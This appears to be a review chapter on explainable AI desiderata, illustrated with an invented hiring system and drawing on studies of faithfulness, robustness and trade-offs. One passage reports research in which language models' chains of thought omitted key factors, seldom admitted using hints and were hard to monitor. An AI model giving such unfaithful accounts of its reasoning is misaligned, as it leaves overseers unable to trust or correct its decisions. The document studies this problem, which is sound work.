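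| Fairness | Researchers' reading of interviews | Researchers' reading of the same interviews | No separate measures and no comparison group |
| Acceptance | Perceived transparency | Applicants' reactions | No test of real understanding |
| Effectiveness | Predicting the model's output | Catching its mistakes | No evidence that one affects the other |

Only trust has a test of the full chain from explanation through understanding to satisfaction of the desideratum, and that test relies on self-ratings. There is no such test for appropriate trust. A longer search would probably find tests for other desiderata, perhaps usability or user satisfaction, which researchers can measure with a questionnaire. It is less likely to find many for legal compliance, safety or morality, for which the 2021 table apparently has only untested claims.

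Some desiderata are hard to test in this way. Accountability matters after a serious error, and researchers can't cause one to test whether an investigator can trace it. Most participants also have nothing at stake. The people who rated the seven charts or predicted the curves were paid volunteers from a recruitment website, and the system they judged had never rejected them for a job. Langer and colleagues expect understanding to matter more after an unfavorable outcome. The students in Kizilcec's course were receiving real grades, and the explanation made a difference only to those who were disappointed with their grades.

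## Whether one gain in understanding can serve many desiderata

Researchers have tested few desiderata individually, so it would help to know whether a remedy for one also works for others. If April, the manager and the developer all depend on the same statement about why April ranked low, the company could help all three by checking that statement once. Zhang and colleagues argue for this approach in detail. They criticize researchers for treating desiderata as independent and equally important, and for expecting explainable AI to satisfy them all at once, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible. In their view, goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness. They therefore recommend that researchers choose a few goals, work out what these depend on, and secure the shared prerequisites first.

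### Three axes for sorting desiderata

Before connecting the desiderata, Zhang and colleagues sort each one by its target, functional role and mode of justification. The table lists the categories on each axis. Its last column gives their main classification of fairness, based on their reading of one paper about it.

| Axis | What it records | Categories | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What has to change | AI system; explanation method; explanation; people; institution | AI system |
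| Functional role | Why people want it | Epistemic (gaining knowledge); action-guiding; protective (reducing harm); psychological; normative (moral or legal support) | Protective |
| Mode of justification | What kind of reason supports it | Descriptive (measurable facts or proofs); instrumental (a means to an end); normative (ethical commitments); meta-normative (rules about other requirements) | Meta-normative |

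Zhang and colleagues call fairness meta-normative because its mathematical standards can conflict. One standard might require that the same share of invited applicants in each age group turn out to be suitable. Another might require that age make no difference to a suitable applicant's chance of an invitation, or to an unsuitable applicant's. If suitable applicants are more common in one group, no realistic system can meet both standards, so the company needs a higher rule for choosing between them. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use fairness as an example of an ordinary normative desideratum, and both labels are reasonable.

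Zhang and colleagues argue that their five functional roles are not arbitrary, because Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight fit the same five roles. This is weak support, since the two papers share an author, Hermanns.

### From a goal to a research task

Zhang and colleagues then propose three steps:

1. *Map the dependencies.* Experts choose a few "downstream" desiderata, the ones people ultimately want in a particular situation, and draw arrows to them from their prerequisites. An arrow means that nobody can meaningfully pursue the second desideratum until the first is satisfied. It doesn't mean that the first causes or logically implies the second.
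2. *Assess feasibility.* The experts look for the points at which the chain breaks because nobody yet knows how to satisfy a prerequisite.
3. *Derive tasks.* They turn each of these points into a research task and decide which discipline should take it on.

The second step uses four criteria. Epistemic accessibility means that researchers have analyzed the desideratum and defined it clearly. Formalizability means that they can express it in formal terms, such as an equation. Algorithmic implementability means that existing computational methods can achieve it. Evaluability means that there are clear measures of how far it is satisfied.

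A desideratum that meets all four is *operationalizable*, so engineers can build it and test it now. A *mechanism-dependent* one first needs something new, such as a better explanation method or a new institutional procedure. A *downstream* one may be out of reach until its prerequisites are feasible, and explanation may contribute to it but can't achieve it alone. Zhang and colleagues add that a low score doesn't make a desideratum invalid, and that people may still satisfy it well enough for their purposes.

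### The human-oversight graph

Their main example is a person who oversees an AI system to reject harmful inputs and correct errors, as the hiring manager might. The downstream desiderata are responsibility and performance. For responsibility, Zhang and colleagues start from the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, such as knowing enough and being able to intervene. They translate these into six desiderata: understandability, contextualization, actionability, efficiency, effectiveness and controllability.

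The finished graph has 17 desiderata. The most basic are those about explanations and explanation methods, followed by those about the AI system and then those about people. In the manager's case, the explanation has to be available and reach her in time. It should help her monitor the system, and it should give causes in an order that lets her work out what went wrong. She can be expected to step in only if the explanation does all of this.

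Some of this is feasible now. Engineers can test faithfulness by changing the inputs that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes as it should. They can monitor a system by looking for unusual cases or estimating how uncertain each output is. Chronology, the requirement that explanations favor more recent causes, has a definition, a mathematical form and methods of evaluation, but current explanation methods mostly lack the causal structure needed to meet it.

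Zhang and colleagues find that understandability is widely discussed but lacks a precise definition, so it is unclear how to formalize, build or measure it. They say the same of effectiveness and contextualization. The lack of a definition for understandability is a serious gap in a graph meant to lead to responsibility, because the manager can't use an explanation she doesn't understand. Speith and colleagues' ability clusters could partly fill this gap by suggesting tests of what managers can do after reading an explanation.

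Engineers can satisfy several of the basic desiderata in the graph with feature attribution, but concept-based methods suit actionability better because they describe a decision through ideas that people recognize, such as "long experience in sales". So two desiderata may both be feasible but need different tools. Zhang and colleagues treat coordinating these tools as a research task, so they don't assume that one explanation will satisfy every desideratum in the graph.

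### The legal-audit graph

The second graph concerns an audit that a company must pass before selling its system. The downstream desiderata are legal compliance and informed consent, which depend on properties of the system such as fairness, privacy and performance. Zhang and colleagues argue that all these properties require auditors to have access to explanations, to be able to understand them, and to be able to discover new facts about the system through them.

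Understandability comes before every property of the system in this graph because the auditors rely on explanations for their information. This ordering seems to support Langer and colleagues' view that understanding is pivotal, but it shows only what auditors need in order to *know* that a system protects privacy. A system that stores no personal data protects privacy whether or not anyone understands it.

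Auditors may not need explanations even to know whether a system has these properties. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the properties have established measures that don't involve explainable AI. Researchers have done little to explore how explanations could demonstrate them, except for fairness.

The two graphs also differ in how they treat security and safety, which Zhang and colleagues combine under the name "resilience". Resilience has a protective role in the oversight graph, where the manager needs the system to be safe, and an epistemic role in the audit graph, where the auditor needs to find out whether it is safe. This difference is close to Langer and colleagues' distinction between substantial and epistemic satisfaction, and it matters for every arrow in the graphs.

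### Does a robust system need robust explanations?

One particularly strong claim in the oversight graph is that performance depends on security and safety, which rely on the robustness of the AI system, which is "ultimately grounded" in the robustness of its explanations. A system is robust, roughly, if small changes in its input don't disrupt its output, and an explanation is robust if such changes don't disrupt the explanation.

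The last link is doubtful as a claim about what makes a system robust. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) describes an attack that changes a picture slightly, so that the classifier gives the same label but the map of important pixels changes completely. The paper also reports that making a classifier more robust does not guarantee more robust explanations, and it presents a method that separates the two kinds of robustness across several model types and datasets.

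Others have argued that the influence runs in the opposite direction, from the model's properties to its explanations. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) says that the robustness of explanations is directly tied to that of the model, and describes making the model robust first as a natural strategy. That doesn't always work either. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to fool it, often makes the features of image classifiers easier for people to interpret. But with some other kinds of data, it can make explanations less faithful.

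The link is more plausible as a claim about *knowing* that a system is robust, but even then it needs changing. Suppose the cutoff on the hiring test is 60 points. April scores 59, and another applicant with an almost identical résumé scores 60. A faithful explanation of April's rank will consist mostly of her test score, while one for the other applicant may give more weight to her work experience. The explanations differ sharply because the system treats the two women very differently. A method designed to give similar people similar explanations might hide the cutoff, leading the developer to think the system is more robust than it is.

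A developer who uses explanations to judge robustness therefore needs to know whether a sudden change in them comes from the explanation method or from the system. More stable explanations will help her if the method is the source, but a change that comes from the system is what she was looking for. She can also learn about robustness without explanations, by altering applications slightly and recording how far their ranks move.

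Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of such arrows. Their general instructions say that desiderata for explanations usually presuppose desiderata for the system, but their oversight graph places explanations beneath the system. Each order makes sense for a different purpose. A system has to be fair before an explanation can truthfully show that it is, but an auditor may need the explanation to know that the system is fair. If an arrow doesn't distinguish these meanings, a company might improve its explanations when it should repair the system.

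The graphs, like the classification, rest on expert judgment, and Zhang and colleagues present them only as conceptual models. Each arrow is an untested hypothesis about where to direct effort.

### Faithfulness as a shared prerequisite

*Why do explanations fail?*, a review by Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), supports one part of this view. It sorts the failures reported in the literature into those of the system and those that arise when people interpret its explanations. The system may make a wrong prediction or give explanations that are unfaithful or contradict one another. People may receive an explanation in the wrong format, find that it conflicts with what they know, or draw a mistaken conclusion from it. The typology doesn't measure how common each failure is, but it helps to show which failures could share a remedy.

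Bove and colleagues argue that developers should assess faithfulness first. They can do this without involving users, and the result affects how they interpret every later test. For example, if the manager makes poor decisions after reading an explanation, developers can't tell whether she misunderstood it until they know whether it was faithful.

Faithfulness is also the strongest candidate for serving many desiderata, because the main gap for nine of the 29 is not knowing what led to an output or an error. If the feedback gives April's test score as the reason when the system relied mainly on her address, she will practice in vain, the manager won't notice possible discrimination, and the developer will look for the fault in the wrong place. An investigator relying on the same explanation may blame the firm that supplied the test. Checking the explanation against the system once could prevent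 all four mistakes.

The benefit doesn't extend to every desideratum. April's false explanation, for example, might raise acceptance more than a true one would. Even where faithfulness is needed, it isn't enough. The charts that misled Sam about older applicants could all have been faithful, because his mistake was drawing a conclusion about groups from individual cases. The experiment by Baer and colleagues also showed that a more faithful explanation may leave people no better at predicting the system.

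The check is also less purely technical than Bove and colleagues suggest, because someone first has to decide what the explanation should represent. Suppose a simpler ranking system moves applicants down ten places only if they have both a low test score and a gap in employment, and April has both. One method scores each input by how many places April would move up if that input alone were removed, so each gets a score of ten. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, instead divides the ten places between the inputs by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could enter the calculation, so each gets a score of five.

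Both scores represent the same system correctly. The first is more useful to April, who wants to know what she could change, while the second suits someone who wants the shares to add up to the whole effect. Bove and colleagues also point out that SHAP and another popular method, LIME, can disagree even if both are faithful. A company can rule out false explanations for everyone at once, but it still has to choose among the faithful ones based on what each person wants to know.

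### When a language model writes its own explanation

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text, called a chain of thought, may not faithfully explain how they reach the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Other tests put a hint to the answer in the question and check whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models are still more faithful than others, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that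 stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. It also cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the model's answer is settled.

The instructions to models in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) distinguish two faults: including something that isn't part of the true reasoning, and omitting something that causally mattered. The second is harder to notice. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research where models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they had omitted key factors. A hiring system built on a language model might write April a fluent paragraph about her test score without mentioning that her address also affected the decision. Since faithfulness varies with the model and the task, the company can't assume that a result from one model will hold for its own, particularly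 if its own is newer.

### Remedies for the other failures

*Unstable explanations* give different reasons for cases that seem alike. Many post-hoc methods randomly vary an application and measure how the system responds, so they may explain the same rejection differently each time they are run. Developers can replace the random step with a fixed one. They can also combine several explanations and mark uncertain results, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) proposes. This would help anyone who must rely on a single explanation, including April, the manager and an investigator.

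Some researchers instead retrain the AI system so that its explanations become more stable or different explanation methods agree. Bove and colleagues find this paradoxical, since an explanation method is meant to give insight into the model. Retraining might also change who gets an interview, and the company would then have to check other desiderata again, such as fairness, accuracy and safety.

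*An unsuitable format* is harder to fix for everyone at once. In a design workshop for a diagnostic tool, many doctors wanted to see alternative hypotheses instead of the scores for individual inputs that the designers had provided. Better labels on the scores would not have shown them those alternatives. The company can ask both April and the developer what they want to know, but it will probably need a different explanation for each. Langer and colleagues suggest combining several explanation methods, or letting people request further information and other formats as needed.

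To remedy *missing background knowledge*, Langer and colleagues propose that experts in education help design instruction in the basics of AI systems, as a foundation for partly satisfying many desiderata. A manager who has learned that such systems usually find patterns in past data will know that old hiring decisions can affect today's ranking. This could help her judge fairness, notice when the system may fail and decide how far to trust it, but it won't teach her the law or the demands of the job.

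Knowledge can also lead people to doubt an accurate prediction. Bove and colleagues describe experts who did so because its explanation conflicted with their past experience. In other cases, such a conflict led people to find a fault in the system or discover something new. If an explanation surprises an experienced manager, she shouldn't dismiss either it or her own judgment until somebody has checked the case.

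Overconfidence affects almost any desideratum that depends on someone's judgment. Bove and colleagues cite studies in which people found longer explanations more plausible, and others in which people formed an opinion from the first information they received. A warning about what an explanation can't show, like the one in Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, could help many people at once. So could a standard fact sheet for each explanation method, which Bove and colleagues recommend.

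A fact sheet for the hiring charts might say that they explain individual ranks, don't compare groups and don't show what would change a decision. The first two facts would have warned Sam, and the third would warn April. Even developers need such information, because they often don't know the assumptions behind the methods they use. The warnings might make people less satisfied with the charts, but that is acceptable if their confidence was unjustified.

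### One explanation, two gains and a loss

Even a faithful explanation that everybody understands can satisfy one desideratum and undermine another. Langer and colleagues mention a company that wants to be transparent because the law requires it, but also wants a selection test that applicants can't game. The invented hiring example can show how these wishes conflict.

In that example, 1,170 of the 1,500 applicants reached the cutoff on the timed test, and the company invited 390 of them to interview. Suppose 780 of the 1,170 could do the job well, but only 70 of the 330 who missed the cutoff could. The next year's applicants are just like them, but the company now sends everyone a truthful letter with the cutoff, the time limit and some typical questions. The 330 who would have missed the cutoff then practice until they reach it. The company again invites 390 applicants to interview, choosing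 them at random from those who reach the cutoff.

| Expected result | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who reach the cutoff | 1,170 | 1,500 |
| Invitation rate, under 50 | 30% | 26% |
| Invitation rate, 50 or over | 18% | 26% |
| Invited applicants who could do the job well | 260 | 221 |

The letter makes the system more transparent and makes it meet Sam's standard of fairness. It also makes the system less effective, because 39 fewer of the people invited could do the job well. All three effects come from the same gain in understanding.

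There is a loss only if the test was useful. If 220 of the 330 could have done the job well, suitable applicants would have been equally common above and below the cutoff, and the company would still have invited 260 suitable applicants. The executives may not know whether the test was useful. The gain in fairness is also uncertain. If only the 100 younger applicants who would have missed the cutoff had time to practice, the rates would be about 31% and 17%, slightly further apart than before.

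The company could avoid some of the conflict by choosing criteria that are harder to game. If it tells April that two more years of experience would help, she will find that hard to fake. If it tells her that her address counts against her, she could give a friend's address instead. The company should then question whether to use addresses at all, as well as whether to disclose that it does. But some good tests depend on secrecy, because an exam measures much less once candidates have memorized the answers.

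### Privacy, security and the right amount of detail

Chazette and colleagues record in their catalogue that an explanation can harm privacy as well as help to protect it. For example, the company might tell April that an applicant with a similar résumé got an interview because he had worked abroad. In a small profession, she could probably work out who he was.

Security involves the same kind of conflict. A developer who learns which odd phrases in a résumé confuse the system can make it more robust, but an applicant who learns the same thing can exploit it, so the company shouldn't publish everything the developer needs to know. Explanations can also reduce safety without revealing any secrets. Chazette and colleagues warn that explanations may distract users in critical situations, so a driver might be better off getting a full explanation after an emergency.

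More detail doesn't help everyone either. According to Langer and colleagues, technical details may improve an expert developer's understanding but hinder a novice's. Yet experts don't always want more detail. A new manager who is learning to use the hiring system may want a detailed explanation, while an experienced one with 40 applicants to review may reject a system that makes her read anything unnecessary. Too much detail probably helps neither of them under time pressure.

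A single explanation of medium length might suit nobody. The company could instead give the manager a short reason with a link to further details, as long as the short reason includes everything she needs to know. If it is only "low test score", she may never open the page about the missing parental leave. The designers therefore have to decide what everyone must see and what people can look up.

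### Gains for one person at another's expense

Conflicts between people are harder to settle by changing the format. In the 2018 experiment by Langer and other colleagues, more information made a selection procedure seem more transparent but less acceptable. A regulator who wants transparency might welcome that result more than the company, which wants applicants to accept the procedure. Langer and colleagues add that people who want the same thing may still disagree about how much is enough. They recommend examining all stakeholders' desiderata case by case, with lawyers and philosophers helping to decide which trade-offs are justified.

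A company may also use a true explanation for its own benefit. In the simpler ranking system, April fell ten places because she had both a low test score and a gap in her employment. The company could truthfully tell her that she would not have fallen without the gap, and not mention the test. She would then have no reason to question the time limit, and the executives might prefer that. Bove and colleagues warn that this can happen when several explanations are available. A check for faithfulness wouldn't prevent it, because the statement about the gap is true.

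The company could deal with some of these conflicts by giving people different amounts of information. Sam could examine the cutoff, the full data and the system's weaknesses under a duty of confidentiality, while April receives the main reasons for her own rejection and a way to appeal. Sam could then tell applicants whether the test treats older people unfairly without publishing the questions. April would benefit from what he has learned, but she would have to trust his report. She would have more reason to trust it if someone other than the company chose and paid him.
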